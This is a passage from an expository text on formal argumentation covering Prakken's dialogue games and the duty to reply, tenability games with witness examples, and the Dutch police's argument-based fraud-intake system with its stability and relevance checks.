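An inverted burden can even make a missed reply more damaging. Suppose the patient's lawyer has a hospital record that contradicts the doctor and is as credible as her testimony, but the hearing closes before he can produce it. The record would have moved her defence from IN to undecided under plain grounded semantics, but with the burden on her it would have moved the defence from IN to OUT, and the patient would have won.

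## Prakken's dialogue game and the duty to reply

The patient's lawyer lost because the hearing closed at the wrong moment, and the models of burden take the closing time as given. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) instead defines a game that has a current winner after every move, so a dialogue can stop at any time and still have an outcome.

Philosophers who study such dialogues usually let them run until the proponent withdraws the main claim or the opponent concedes it. Prakken doubts that this happens often. People can ask for advice and look things up during an argument, so they can nearly always find another reply. If they can't, they can still demand a reason for the other side's latest premise. Most dialogues therefore end because the participants agree to stop or somebody stops them. If a player can lose only by giving in, the best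 strategy is to keep talking until the other side gets tired.

### Attacks and surrenders

The proponent opens with a claim or an argument. Every later move replies to one particular move by the other player, though not necessarily the latest one, and each reply either attacks that move or surrenders to it:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Ask why | Concede the statement |
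| Ask why | Give an argument for the statement | Retract the statement |
| Give an argument | Ask why about a premise, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

A move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are *out*. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. The proponent is the current winner while the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is.

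This is close to the grounded labelling, but the labels apply to moves, and a bare question counts as a move. Every reply comes after its target, so the moves form a tree with no loops. Prakken proves that each finite dialogue has exactly one labelling, which leaves no move undecided.

### Is Paul's car safe?

In Prakken's running example, Paul is the proponent and Olga the opponent.

| Move | Replies to | Current winner |
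|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe | – | Paul |
| 2. Olga asks why | 1 | Olga |
| 3. Paul argues that it has an airbag | 2 | Paul |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag | 3 | Paul |
| 5. Olga argues that it is still not safe, since newspapers reported airbags expanding without cause | 3 | Olga |
| 6. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this | 5 | Olga |
| 7. Paul argues that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters | 5 | Paul |
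| 8. Olga argues that the car is not safe because its top speed is very high | 3 | Olga |

Move 7 puts the newspaper argument out. The airbag argument then has no successful attacker, so it is in, which puts Olga's question out and Paul's claim in. Move 8 attacks the airbag argument on different grounds, and Paul is losing until he replies.

The two concessions change nothing, because a player can accept a premise without accepting the conclusion. Read literally, one clause of the published definition would make Olga's concession about the airbag settle the whole argument in Paul's favour. Prakken can't mean that, since her later attacks would then have no effect.

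Paul may well have an answer to move 8. In an earlier version of the dialogue, in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken 2001), he could reply that people can drive fast cars slowly. That one reply would put him back in the lead. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken 2006), he retracts his claim instead. Retracting surrenders to Olga's first question, and the rules do not let a player take back a surrender. Until he retracted, Paul was losing only because he had not answered move 8.

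Olga never answers Paul's point about newspapers. A policy debater would call the point dropped, and it stays in. She loses only her newspaper argument as a result, because her argument about top speed is enough to defeat Paul's claim.

### The burden to attack

Prakken says that a player who is losing has a *burden to attack*. When Olga asks why the car is safe, Paul has to answer, or he loses if the dialogue stops there. Once he mentions the airbag, the burden passes to her. This burden is similar to the tactical burden in court, except that the moves alone determine who has it, so nobody has to guess how a judge would weigh the evidence.

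In Prakken's game, a question is enough to shift the burden of proof. Any premise holds until somebody questions it, then fails until somebody supports it, whereas in Carneades the effect of questioning a premise depends on its type. Attackers must also support their premises when asked. Paul, for example, could have asked Olga why she thinks the top speed is high. Other games differ on whether attackers must defend their attacks.

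Other dialogue games impose a stronger duty to reply. Prakken's 2006 review describes two influential ones:

- In Mackenzie's game from 1979, silence implies consent. When one player makes a claim, the other becomes committed to it too, and can end that commitment only by challenging it.
- In a game that Walton and Krabbe published in 1995, each turn must answer everything in the other player's last turn except concessions. If that turn contained an argument, the reply must concede or challenge every premise, including unstated ones.

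Walton and Krabbe's rules would not allow Paul and Olga's conversation, because Olga could not leave the point about newspapers for later. The game also stops after a fixed number of turns, and a player wins only if the other has conceded or retracted a main claim. Two stubborn players will therefore draw, even if one has left a strong objection unanswered for most of the debate. If the rules instead impose a burden to attack, the player who owes an answer loses.

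### Who may speak, and when

Prakken classifies the rules for taking turns by three choices, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Ronald Loui:

| Choice | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to any one move | One only | Several, including in later turns |
| Moves in a turn | One | Several |
| When the turn passes | As soon as the speaker is winning | The speaker may go on |

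In the strictest games, a player must also respond immediately to the other player's last move. Prakken thinks how strict the rules should be depends on the setting. Strict rules keep players from wasting time when it is short, while looser rules let them explore alternatives and return to earlier choices when they have more of it.

The loosest protocol in the 2005 paper lets either player speak at any time after the first two moves, and accepts any well-formed reply to any earlier move. The dialogue therefore stays on the subject only if the players cooperate. Suppose Paul had also argued that his car did well in a crash test, but withdrew that argument when Olga asked for the score and relied on the airbag instead. The protocol would still let Olga spend ten minutes attacking crash tests.

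To prevent this, Prakken defines an attacking move as *relevant* if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same point would have been. Attacks on the crash test are not relevant because Paul's claim no longer depends on the test. The definition concerns only the structure of the dialogue, so an argument such as "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could count as relevant.

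Prakken combines this requirement with a rule that the turn passes as soon as the speaker is winning. In each turn, a player makes any relevant concessions and then one successful attack. Olga could not raise the newspapers and the top speed together, because she would already be winning after the first and the second would change nothing. In the bus debate, the negative would have to make its three objections one at a time and wait for an answer to each, so the affirmative would never face all three at once with time to answer only two.

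A weaker version of relevance lets a player build a lead. A *winning part* for Olga is a part of the dialogue that would be enough on its own to keep her ahead. It contains a successful attack on Paul's claim, everything he said against that attack, and a successful answer to each of his points. A move is *weakly relevant* if it creates a new winning part for the speaker or removes one of the other player's. Olga can now raise both objections in one turn, and Paul has to defeat both before he leads again. Prakken suggests weak relevance for settings such as parliamentary debate, where the parties can't reply to each point immediately. However, weak relevance also brings back the problem in the bus debate.

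*On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, McBurney and colleagues, 2007) compares three requirements for a relevant argument. The first is that it changes the status of the dialogue's first argument, which is close to Prakken's stricter definition. The second is only that it connects to the first argument through a chain of attacks, and the third is that it connects to the latest argument. In the dialogues studied, any argument that meets the first or third requirement also meets the second. But some arguments change the result without answering the latest argument, and others answer it without affecting the result, so a rule that players must respond to what the other side has just said does not guarantee that their replies will matter to the verdict.

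### Filibusters and repairs

Relevance rules stop a player from wasting time on abandoned points, but not from filibustering with questions. Olga can ask why the car is safe, then why Paul believes it has an airbag, then why he trusts the manual that mentions one. Each question is relevant because it puts her back in the lead, and asking takes less effort than answering.

Prakken's 2006 review mentions two remedies. The players can start from agreed facts that neither may dispute, or a third party can shift the burden to the challenger, as the judge did in Prakken's sales contract example. Prakken also considers a rule that players may not challenge statements they are already committed to. Other limits, such as not challenging too much, could remain conventions, because people are often cooperative enough to follow them. Prakken does not expect this of self-interested software, which "will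 explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing", so its designers may have to turn the conventions into rules.

A cap on the number of turns also ends a filibuster, but possibly in the filibusterer's favour. Under the strict relevance rule, a turn passes only when the speaker has taken the lead, so whoever completed the last turn is winning, however many branches the dialogue has. Each extra turn reverses the result, as in the fishing example. If Olga has the last turn, she can win by questioning just one premise that supports Paul's claim and that nobody has questioned yet.

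Allowing only one reply to each move saves time, but a player who picks the wrong argument cannot try another. If Paul had answered Olga's first question with the crash test and then had to withdraw it, he could not have mentioned the airbag. Prakken warned in 2001 that under such a rule "mistakes can be fatal", even for a player who could have won by choosing differently.

A compromise is to let players go back, but only within the current line of the dispute. Prakken shows with an abstract example that this can still be unfair. Here is a version about brakes:

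1. Paul says that his car is safe.
2. Olga replies that its brakes are faulty.
3. Paul says that the garage passed them in May.
4. Olga says that the garage moved that inspection to June.
5. Paul goes back to move 2 and says that in that case the garage passed them in June.
6. Olga says that the garage did no inspections in June, so it can't have moved this one there.

Olga's last point defeats her own objection to the May inspection. Paul could win by repeating her point in reply to move 4, but he left that line of argument when he went back to move 2, and the rule does not let him return. He also can't use the May inspection against move 2 again, because players may not give the same reply to the same move twice. Everything said so far supports his claim, but he can't win without a new argument.

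Even the sensible requirement that players stay consistent can prevent a player from repairing their position. In another of Prakken's examples, the proponent gives up on a statement and finds a better argument, but never formally retracts the statement. The proponent later needs to use the statement's negation in a reply, which would be inconsistent with the unretracted statement. But retracting it is now irrelevant, so the rules forbid it.

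Requiring every move to have a stated target also excludes some kinds of cross-examination, as Prakken acknowledges. Suppose a witness claims to have been at home with the suspect. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away during the summer. These questions work because the witness can't tell what they are leading to. They don't fit the framework because the prosecutor doesn't say at the outset which statement each one attacks.

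### When does the current winner deserve to win?

The current winner depends on the moves the players have actually made. A logician would rather take the premises they put forward, work out every argument those premises support, and check whether the main claim survives. Gordon, Loui and the logician Gerhard Brewka all use some version of that method to decide who is winning. Prakken's 2001 paper gives several reasons for judging by the moves instead. This avoids repeating work the players have already done, and people using a mediation or teaching system can follow it more easily. If the outcome depended only on the premises, there would also be little reason to regulate who replies to what.

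The two methods ought to agree, and Prakken asks when they do. A protocol is *sound* if the proponent is the current winner only when the statements in the dialogue justify the main claim, and *fair* if the proponent is the current winner whenever they justify it. The main result in the 2005 paper covers both properties. If a dialogue is finite, nobody surrenders, and the players have made every relevant argument that their own premises imply, then the proponent is the current winner if and only if the defended part of the dialogue contains a justified argument for the main claim under grounded semantics. An argument is defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered "why" and the player has retracted no part of it.

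Prakken excludes surrenders because a player can always concede needlessly and lose a winning position. The other condition, which Prakken calls *logical completion*, is more demanding. If an argument can be built from premises already in the dialogue and would defeat an argument there, a player must have made it in reply to every occurrence of the argument it defeats.

A counterexample with four arguments shows why the condition is needed. Prakken uses only letters, but Paul and Olga can supply the content:

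| Argument | Who makes it | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car is safe, since it has an airbag and Paul drives it only at low speed | Paul | – |
| B. It is not safe, since airbags can expand without cause | Olga | A |
| C. This one can't, since it switches itself off at low speed | Paul | B |
| D. The airbag is then off whenever Paul drives, so it does not make the car safe | Nobody yet | A |

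If the dialogue stops after C, B is out, A is in and Paul wins. But D follows from what Paul has said, and no argument available from the dialogue defeats it. With D in the graph, grounded semantics labels A OUT.

Olga could not have used D in her first turn, because it needs a premise that Paul revealed only in C. If the rules allow only one reply to each move, she can never use D, because she has already answered A with B. She also can't use it if the rules allow several replies but the debate ends after three moves.

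A turn limit can therefore break the condition the theorem depends on. The outcome may still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Prakken defends logical completion as realistic because players can lose by mistake, for example by failing to state an argument they have. That defence is reasonable if the player had a turn in which to state the argument, but here D is missing only because of the turn limit.

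A judge could try to finish the debate afterwards. Prakken proves a second pair of results about dialogues that continue using only arguments from the defended statements. If the proponent can force a win in such a continuation, those statements justify the main claim. The converse holds provided the continuation does not enlarge the set of defended arguments. The set can grow when an argument already available answers an open question and so restores another argument to the set. In the airbag example, the judge would add D and find for Olga.

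This remedy covers only arguments that can be built from what the players said. If the original dialogue stops after Olga mentions the top speed, and nobody has said that people can drive fast cars slowly, the judge can't construct Paul's answer from the transcript. For the same reason, the judge can't use the hospital record in the malpractice case. Soundness and fairness relate the verdict to what the players said, so neither protects a debater who had more to say but no time to say it.

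It is debatable whether a judge should add even D. Prakken's 2001 paper allows for counting only the arguments the players made, those that someone can work out with limited effort, or everything the players' premises imply. Prakken notes that in some civil procedures an argument that neither party stated is legally irrelevant, and most policy debate judges would say the same. The 2001 rule for winning is more cautious than the 2005 rule. A player who has just moved wins only if the other player has no relevant reply available from what has already been said. After C, Olga can still reply with D, so nobody has won yet. Prakken proves this rule sound and fair for a protocol that lets players return to any earlier point where a reply would be relevant. But a judge who must name a winner when time runs out can't use it to choose one.

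Evenly balanced arguments can fall outside the 2005 theorem. Suppose Paul and Olga argue about Nixon, and the Quaker and Republican arguments defeat each other. Each speaker can answer the other by repeating their own argument, and whoever has just done so is winning. Because they could go on forever, no finite dialogue is logically complete, and whoever speaks last wins the tie. A protocol based on the argument game with strict defeat would give the tie to the opponent instead.

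### Loui on limited resources

In the lecture slides *Formalizing the procedural layer*, Prakken attributes to Loui and Gordon the view that limits on time and effort belong in the rules of procedure rather than in the logic itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence had designed logics for reasoning with incomplete information partly so that reasoners could manage with limited time and computing power, but those logics turned out to need a lot of computation.

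Loui's *Process and Policy* (1998), which first appeared as a technical report in 1992, develops this idea. It treats rules that can conflict with one another as policies, which inform deliberation but do not settle the result by themselves. Loui argues that debate-like procedures suit such deliberation when resources are limited and the reasoner has to search for arguments one at a time. Part of the justification is that debate controls the search, since the losing side knows which arguments to attack and does not have to work out everything that might be said on the subject.

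According to Prakken, most of Loui's protocols require each move to change "current opinion", meaning the status that the logic gives the main claim given everything said so far. Prakken agrees with the aim but prefers to use the status of the moves. In the airbag example, once Paul has said C, his own premises imply D, so current opinion is still against him if the computation gets as far as finding D. Loui's rule would then forbid C, and Paul would have to look for a better answer. Under Prakken's definition, C is relevant because it makes Paul the current winner.

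Loui's version protects Olga from losing to an argument she had no turn to answer, but somebody has to do the reasoning after every move, and in a large debate there may not be time for that. If the search stops before it reaches D, C is legal after all and Paul leads.

Prakken reports that Loui wanted protocols to be both fair and effective, which is hard when time is limited. He and Loui both think the right protocol depends on the circumstances. Prakken gives the example of a dispute that needs a quick decision, where allowing only one reply makes players lead with their strongest arguments. But a one-reply rule also permanently prevents Olga from using D, and relaxing it helps her only if she gets another turn.

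## Tenability games and whether attackers must defend their attacks

In Prakken's car example, Olga loses her argument about newspapers but retakes the lead with a new one about top speed, without first having to rescue the old one. Andrews and colleagues think standard semantics require too little of the attacker. The defender must answer every objection from one consistent position, while the attacker can switch between objections that contradict each other and need not defend any of them. Andrews and colleagues call this "Master versus Ignoramus", and in *Tenability and Weak Semantics* they define three alternatives that require more of the attacker.

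### Two witnesses against Miss Scarlett

Miss Scarlett says that she was not at the scene of a crime. Four people testify:

- Colonel Mustard saw her leaving the library by the west exit at the time of the crime.
- Mr Green saw her leaving the library by the east exit at that time.
- Mrs White says that Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening.
- Professor Plum says that Green and White were with him in the study all evening.

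The published story puts the crime in the ballroom. This must be a mistake, because anyone who saw her at the library would then give her an alibi. The example works if the crime happened in the library.

Scarlett's two accusers, Mustard and Green, contradict each other about the exit. She can answer Mustard with White's testimony or Green with Plum's, but White and Plum contradict each other about where they were, so she can't answer both accusers without contradicting herself.

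An admissible set containing Scarlett's claim would need White to counter Mustard and Plum to counter Green, but the set would then contain a conflict. No admissible set therefore contains her claim, so the standard semantics do not accept it.

The discussion game that Caminada describes for preferred semantics shows how Scarlett loses. The opponent only asks questions, and may return to any earlier answer. Scarlett relies on White when asked why she rejects Mustard's testimony, and on Plum when asked about Green's. The opponent then points out that she has contradicted herself, because relying on Plum means rejecting White, and never has to say which exit she used.

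Under tenability, the opponent cannot use both Mustard and Green, because they contradict each other. If the opponent relies on Mustard, Scarlett answers with White. If the opponent relies on Green, she answers with Plum. Her claim is *tenable* because she has a consistent reply to every consistent line of attack, even though her reply depends on the attack.

If White and Plum had not testified, her claim would be untenable even though her accusers contradict each other. She would have no answer to Mustard, and a single consistent attack that she can't answer is enough to defeat the claim. An argument that attacks itself never counts, because no consistent position can include it. This avoids the problem that Kampik and colleagues found with self-attacking arguments in the 2021 burden model.

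Whether Scarlett's claim deserves to survive is debatable. If White is right, nothing discredits Green, and if Plum is right, nothing discredits Mustard. Preferred semantics has two outcomes, one for each possibility, and Scarlett's claim is OUT in both. A prosecutor could also point out that two people saw her leaving the library and disagree only about the door. The opponent can't use this single, consistent argument because it is not in the graph. Andrews and colleagues say they are modelling whether an argument is plausible, not whether anyone can prove it.

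### What each side owes

The definitions compare *positions*, the sets of arguments the two sides have adopted. Position A is *as cogent as* position B if A is conflict-free and attacks every argument in B that attacks A. A is *more cogent* than B if A is as cogent as B but B is not as cogent as A.

A position A is *statically tenable* if, for every finite conflict-free set B, there is a conflict-free set that contains A and is as cogent as B. This covers one exchange, in which the opponent presents a consistent set of objections and the proponent adds whatever is needed to answer them.

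The other two notions are games that can last many turns. The players alternately add to their positions, which must stay conflict-free, and neither may withdraw anything. A player who can't move loses. If the dispute never ends, which can happen only in an infinite graph, the proponent wins.

| Notion | What the proponent owes | What the opponent owes |
|---|---|---|
| Static tenability | One consistent reply to the whole set of objections | A consistent set of objections |
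| Strong tenability | An answer to every attack, consistent with all earlier answers | At least one attack that the proponent's position does not yet answer, consistent with all earlier objections |
| Tenability | The same as in strong tenability | The same as in strong tenability, plus an answer to every attack on the opponent's own arguments |

"Strong" refers to the claim, which must survive an opponent with fewer duties. Every strongly tenable position is tenable, and every tenable position is statically tenable. Admissible sets and Scarlett's claim pass all three tests.

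Even in the tenability game, the duties are slightly unequal. The opponent must bring an attack that the proponent has not countered, while the proponent only has to counter it. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl therefore give the opponent the burden of showing that the proponent's position is unreasonable (*Tenability and Non-Uniform Defense*).

This reverses the grounded game's rule that the proponent loses a tie. In the Nixon diamond, the Quaker argument already attacks the Republican argument, so the opponent has no legal move and the claim that Nixon was a pacifist is tenable. By the same reasoning, the claim that he was not a pacifist is also tenable. A judge choosing between two opposing answers may therefore find both tenable and need another rule to pick a winner.

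### When the first objection fails

Andrews and colleagues show that the two games can differ with an abstract graph of eight arguments. Scarlett's case can be adapted to make a smaller version with six. Mustard and Green still accuse her, but a butler now says that he saw her inside the library, which is compatible with either exit. She has two possible answers, which replace the testimony of White and Plum:

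- The butler spent the evening in the lounge with Mustard. This answers both the butler and Mustard.
- The butler spent the evening in the study with Green. This answers both the butler and Green.

The two answers contradict each other. Suppose that each is stronger than the sightings it answers, so the witnesses cannot defeat it in return.

The strong tenability game can then go as follows:

1. Scarlett says that she was not in the library.
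2. The opponent says that the butler saw her there.
3. Scarlett replies that the butler was in the lounge with Mustard.
4. The opponent says that Green saw her leaving by the east exit.

Scarlett can answer Green only by putting the butler in the study, which contradicts what she said at move 3, so she loses. If she had put the butler in the study at move 3, the opponent would have brought in Mustard instead, so her claim is not strongly tenable.

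It is statically tenable, because she then hears the whole attack before choosing her answer. If the opponent presents the butler and Green together, she says that the butler was in the study with Green, which answers both.

In the tenability game, move 4 is illegal because the opponent has not defended the butler's testimony. Only the argument that the butler was in the study attacks Scarlett's lounge answer, and if he was in the study, he can't have seen her in the library. The opponent has no legal move, so Scarlett wins. Starting with Mustard or Green would not help the opponent, so Scarlett's claim is tenable.

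In the paper's version, the proponent protests, "Now hold on, you haven't defended your own position", and refuses to consider the new attack. Andrews and colleagues think a rational person need not give up a position because of bad-faith arguments.

That is a good reason to discourage objections meant only to use up the other side's time. But an opponent can drop an objection in good faith, and the butler's mistake is not evidence that Green is mistaken. If the judge wants to know whether Scarlett was in the library, strong tenability seems the better test because it lets Green's testimony count. The duty to defend every attack suits a judge who cares more about how the opponent argues.

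The result also depends on how the judge compares the evidence. If the butler's testimony is as credible as Scarlett's answer, it attacks that answer in return and so defends itself. The opponent can then add Green, and her claim is no longer tenable.

### One argument per turn

A turn limit can restrict how many turns each side gets or how much it can say in each one. The number of turns can change the outcome. In the butler example, Scarlett survives one exchange but not two. Static tenability is equivalent to stopping the strong tenability game after the proponent's first reply.

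Andrews and colleagues also prove that limiting how many new arguments a player can add per turn, even to one, never changes who can win the strong tenability game. An opponent with several objections can save some for later, because the opponent does not have to defend the earlier ones in the meantime. The proponent needs to answer only the newest objection. Saying as little as possible is a good strategy for both players, since they might later have to contradict any extra argument they make.

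In the tenability game, the same restriction can change the winner. In a variation on the original four-witness example, Mustard and Green both say she left by the west exit, so they no longer contradict each other. White and Plum still contradict each other, and each is more credible than the witness they answer.

If the opponent presents Mustard and Green together, Scarlett needs both White and Plum, who are incompatible, so she loses. If the opponent can present only one witness per turn and begins with Mustard, she answers with White. The opponent must now defend Mustard before bringing in Green. Only Plum contradicts White, but White contradicts Plum equally, so adding Plum gives Scarlett no new attack to answer, and the rules forbid the move. Even if they allowed it, committing to Plum would prevent the opponent from using Green. Starting with Green leads to the same problem with the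 witnesses' roles swapped.

| | Both witnesses in one turn | One witness per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tenability | The opponent wins | The opponent wins |
| Tenability | The opponent wins | Scarlett wins |

If attackers must defend their attacks, a tight word limit therefore favours the proponent here, because some objections work only together. A rule that passes the turn after one successful attack, such as the strictest rule in Prakken's framework, could have the same effect if the judge also required attackers to defend their attacks.

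The result for strong tenability assumes that the players have as many turns as they need. With a single turn, an opponent limited to one witness could not bring in both Mustard and Green under either set of rules. An AI debate with three rounds and a strict word limit restricts the number and size of turns, so the theorem does not guarantee that its outcome is unaffected.

A relevance rule, which requires every new argument to attack something in the other side's latest position, is safer. Andrews and colleagues report that exactly the same positions remain tenable under this rule. It prevents players from planting "trap arguments", which do nothing when introduced but affect the dispute later. A judge can exclude such arguments without changing who wins under best play.

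### What the games cost a judge

The grounded labelling is quick to compute, and a graph of 20 arguments needs at most about 20 passes. A tenability game on the same graph can last up to 20 moves, and each turn could in principle produce any of 2²⁰ (more than a million) positions.

Andrews and colleagues prove that deciding whether a position is tenable or strongly tenable is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. No known method is guaranteed to be fast on large graphs. Deciding static tenability is Π₂ᴾ-complete. This is generally thought to be easier, but it is still hard because the judge has to check that every possible attack has a defence. Andrews and colleagues point out that some existing semantics are just as hard.

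This may not matter much for a short debate. A graph with 12 arguments has only 4,096 sets of arguments, which a computer can search easily. In the strong tenability game, the result about one-argument turns also helps, because the judge can consider single arguments instead of every combination.

A tenability verdict is harder to explain than one under grounded semantics, where a judge can publish the labels and anyone can check them. Andrews and colleagues say that no assignment of IN, OUT and undecided captures tenability, because the defence depends on the attack. To justify a verdict for Scarlett, the judge has to set out a strategy that covers each line the opponent might take.

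The paper's theorems imply that, in a finite graph, any argument labelled IN under grounded semantics is tenable in all three senses, and any argument labelled OUT is tenable in none. Tenability can therefore change the verdict only for arguments that the grounded labelling leaves undecided, and the judge can skip the game for the rest. Ralph's fishing trip and the free buses thus get the same results as before.

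Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their games have no proof standards and no relation of support. If a waiter confirmed White's account of the evening, the graph could not directly show that this strengthened his account. Adding support would mean deciding, for example, whether the opponent could attack White's account by attacking the waiter's. They recommend using tenability alongside models that deal with proof standards and the structure of arguments.

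Someone also has to supply the argument graph, which the paper describes as the main modelling work in any application. When judging a debate transcript, the choice of what to include in the graph directly affects the verdict. Suppose a judge includes only what the players said in the butler dispute: Scarlett's claim, the butler's sighting, her answer about the lounge, and Green's testimony. Nothing in that graph attacks Green's testimony, so Scarlett's claim fails all three tests. It was tenable in the full graph only because she could also have answered that the butler was in the study with Green, but she never said this.

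## The Dutch police and the question of when to stop

Miss Scarlett's claim failed when the judge's graph left out an answer she could have given. The Netherlands Police have a similar problem with reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and sellers who take the money and send nothing. They get about 40,000 a year, according to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020). Many left out something important, such as whether the buyer paid, so analysts had to contact people and ask. Since September 2019, a program on the police website has asked the questions instead. After each answer, it has to decide whether to ask another question or give its advice.

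The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with Tom, who paid for a tuba on a professional-looking website and never received it. He asks a police officer whether the seller scammed him. At first the officer has only one argument, that people in Tom's situation have usually been scammed. No other argument attacks it, so the grounded labelling makes it IN. But the postal company may have failed to deliver the tuba, and an argument that it did would make the scam argument OUT. The officer therefore asks more questions before answering.

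### Listing what might still turn up

An ordinary argument graph cannot represent a delivery failure that nobody has established yet. An incomplete graph, like the one for the cancelled holiday in the fishing example, can include it as an uncertain argument, which each completion either keeps or leaves out. Attacks can be uncertain too, but a completion can include an attack only if it includes both of the arguments the attack connects.

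Suppose the officer can think of two arguments that might still turn up:

- *Delivery failure*: the tracking code shows that the tuba is stuck in the post, so the seller did not scam Tom.
- *Fake code*: the seller made up the tracking code, so it shows nothing about the post.

The first would attack the scam argument, and the second would attack the first. That gives four completions:

| Delivery failure | Fake code | "The seller scammed Tom" |
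|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | IN |
| Present | Absent | OUT |
| Absent | Present | IN |
| Present | Present | IN |

A claim is *stable* if it has the same label in every completion. (This sense of "stable" is unrelated to "stable semantics".) Tom's claim is not stable, because adding the missing argument about the delivery failure would make it OUT unless someone can show that the code is fake.

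Now suppose the police confirm that the code is fake. Only the last two rows remain possible, and the claim is IN in both, so it is stable. The officer still doesn't know whether anyone will argue that the delivery failed, but no longer needs to ask.

*Relevance* identifies which uncertain items are worth investigating. Including or excluding an item is relevant for a label if, under at least one way of settling all the other uncertain items, that decision determines whether the claim gets the label. In Tom's case, ruling out a delivery failure and confirming that the code is fake are each relevant for IN, and either would make the claim stably IN. Making it stably OUT would require both confirming the delivery failure and ruling out that the code is fake.

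Prakken's relevance rule for dialogue moves is different, because relevance depends on whether a move changes the current winner. Confirming the fake code at the start would leave Tom's claim IN but remove the only threat to it.

### Fifteen facts and five million futures

The police system builds its arguments from facts and rules, using the ASPIC+ framework that van Gijzel and Prakken used to translate Carneades. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, give a simplified rule: someone who paid, waited long enough, received nothing and was not dealing with a trusted shop is usually a victim of fraud. The uncertain items are facts about which the program can ask. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by the police, describes the steps:

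1. The complainant explains in their own words what happened.
2. The program searches the text for patterns that indicate particular facts, and the complainant corrects any mistakes.
3. The program checks whether further answers could change the status of any of seven possible conclusions, such as accepting the complaint, treating it as a civil matter or passing it to a human expert.
4. If they could, it asks the relevant question with the highest priority, on a ranking that police experts drew up in advance, and returns to step 3.
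5. If they could not, it gives its advice and, where it advises against filing a complaint, a reason.

In one of Odekerken's examples, Ann has waited three months for a product but has not said whether she paid. If she did not pay, nothing else she says can establish that she is a victim of fraud, so the police have no reason to ask more. If she did, they need to know more.

The system has 43 rules and 15 facts to ask about. Each fact can be true, false or still unknown, which would allow 3¹⁵ (14,348,907) combinations. Some of these are impossible. For example, someone who ordered nothing can't have received a fake proof of delivery. Excluding the impossible combinations leaves 5,443,200.

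A plain incomplete graph can't exclude impossible combinations of arguments so easily. If one uncertain argument assumes that Ann paid and another assumes that she did not, some completions contain both. A claim can then look unstable because of a situation that could never arise. Odekerken therefore prefers to put the uncertainty in the facts when a system reasons with rules.

Stopping at stability also shortens the dialogue. Leijten's (2019) master's thesis on inquiry between software agents describes the usual approach, in which the agents make every move that could affect the outcome before they stop. This gives reliable results but long dialogues with redundant moves.

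The developers tried a machine-learning program too, which predicted the advice directly from the first complaint, but it did not account for missing information and could not explain its advice well. They also lacked good training data because analysts often had no time to ask every relevant question.

### The cost of checking

An incomplete graph with 20 uncertain arguments can have more than a million completions, though each is quick to label. A program can show that a claim is not stable by finding one completion that changes its label, but to show that the claim is stable, it may have to rule out such a change in every completion.

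Deciding stability under grounded semantics is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Deciding relevance is NP-complete for incomplete graphs. In the police version of ASPIC+, stability remains coNP-complete, but relevance is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder. Odekerken attributes the difference to the requirement that the facts be consistent.

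The police needed answers while a complainant waited, so they used an approximation. Odekerken, Testerink and Bex (2019), in *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry*, introduced stability as a way to avoid unnecessary questions. The number of steps their algorithm takes grows at most with the square of the number of statements and rules, as Mailly and Rossit (2020) report in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) developed the approach further in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*.

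Any conclusion that either algorithm classifies as stable is stable, but both sometimes miss stable conclusions, which leads to unnecessary questions. This is also the safer kind of error for a judge, who might doubt a settled verdict but would not treat an unsettled one as final.

The 2025 paper by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues gives exact algorithms for both problems. The algorithms use answer set programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver searches for one. They are fast enough on real police data to use online. In Odekerken's tests, the exact stability check was faster than the approximation when all rules had equal priority. For plain incomplete graphs, exact relevance algorithms can handle hundreds of arguments under grounded semantics. The worst case therefore matters less in practice than the complexity results suggest,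 at least for graphs of this size.

### Results at the police

By the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used the intake system more than 300,000 times. To measure its speed, Odekerken generated 160,000 sets of known facts, ranging from none to all 15. The stability check took 1.7 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many facts were unknown. In a poll during the first years of use, complainants rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average.

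Police analysts also assess the complaints that people submit, usually without relying on the system's advice. Their assessments agree with that advice in about 85% of cases. This figure covers only submitted complaints, so it probably provides little evidence about people who followed advice not to file one. It also measures the whole system, including the rules and the reading of the text, not just the decision about when to stop.

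One reason for disagreement is that analysts decide later and may know more. For example, the police may since have investigated the web shop because of other complaints and found it fraudulent. Even if the system's conclusion is stable, meaning that no answer the complainant could give would change it, information from elsewhere still could.

A second police system uses stability and relevance to help analysts classify web shops. Its uncertain facts include possible corrections, so the list of possible arguments covers mistakes in the existing evidence as well as gaps in it. For example, if the program finds a trustmark logo on a site that the trustmark company does not list, it constructs an argument that the shop is misusing the logo. An analyst can then look at the image and report that it is not a trustmark logo.

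### Relevance for a set of arguments

A judge may care about a whole position, not just one claim. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) ask which uncertain items could affect whether a given set of arguments is an extension. Under grounded semantics, a set is an extension if it contains exactly the arguments that the judge should accept.

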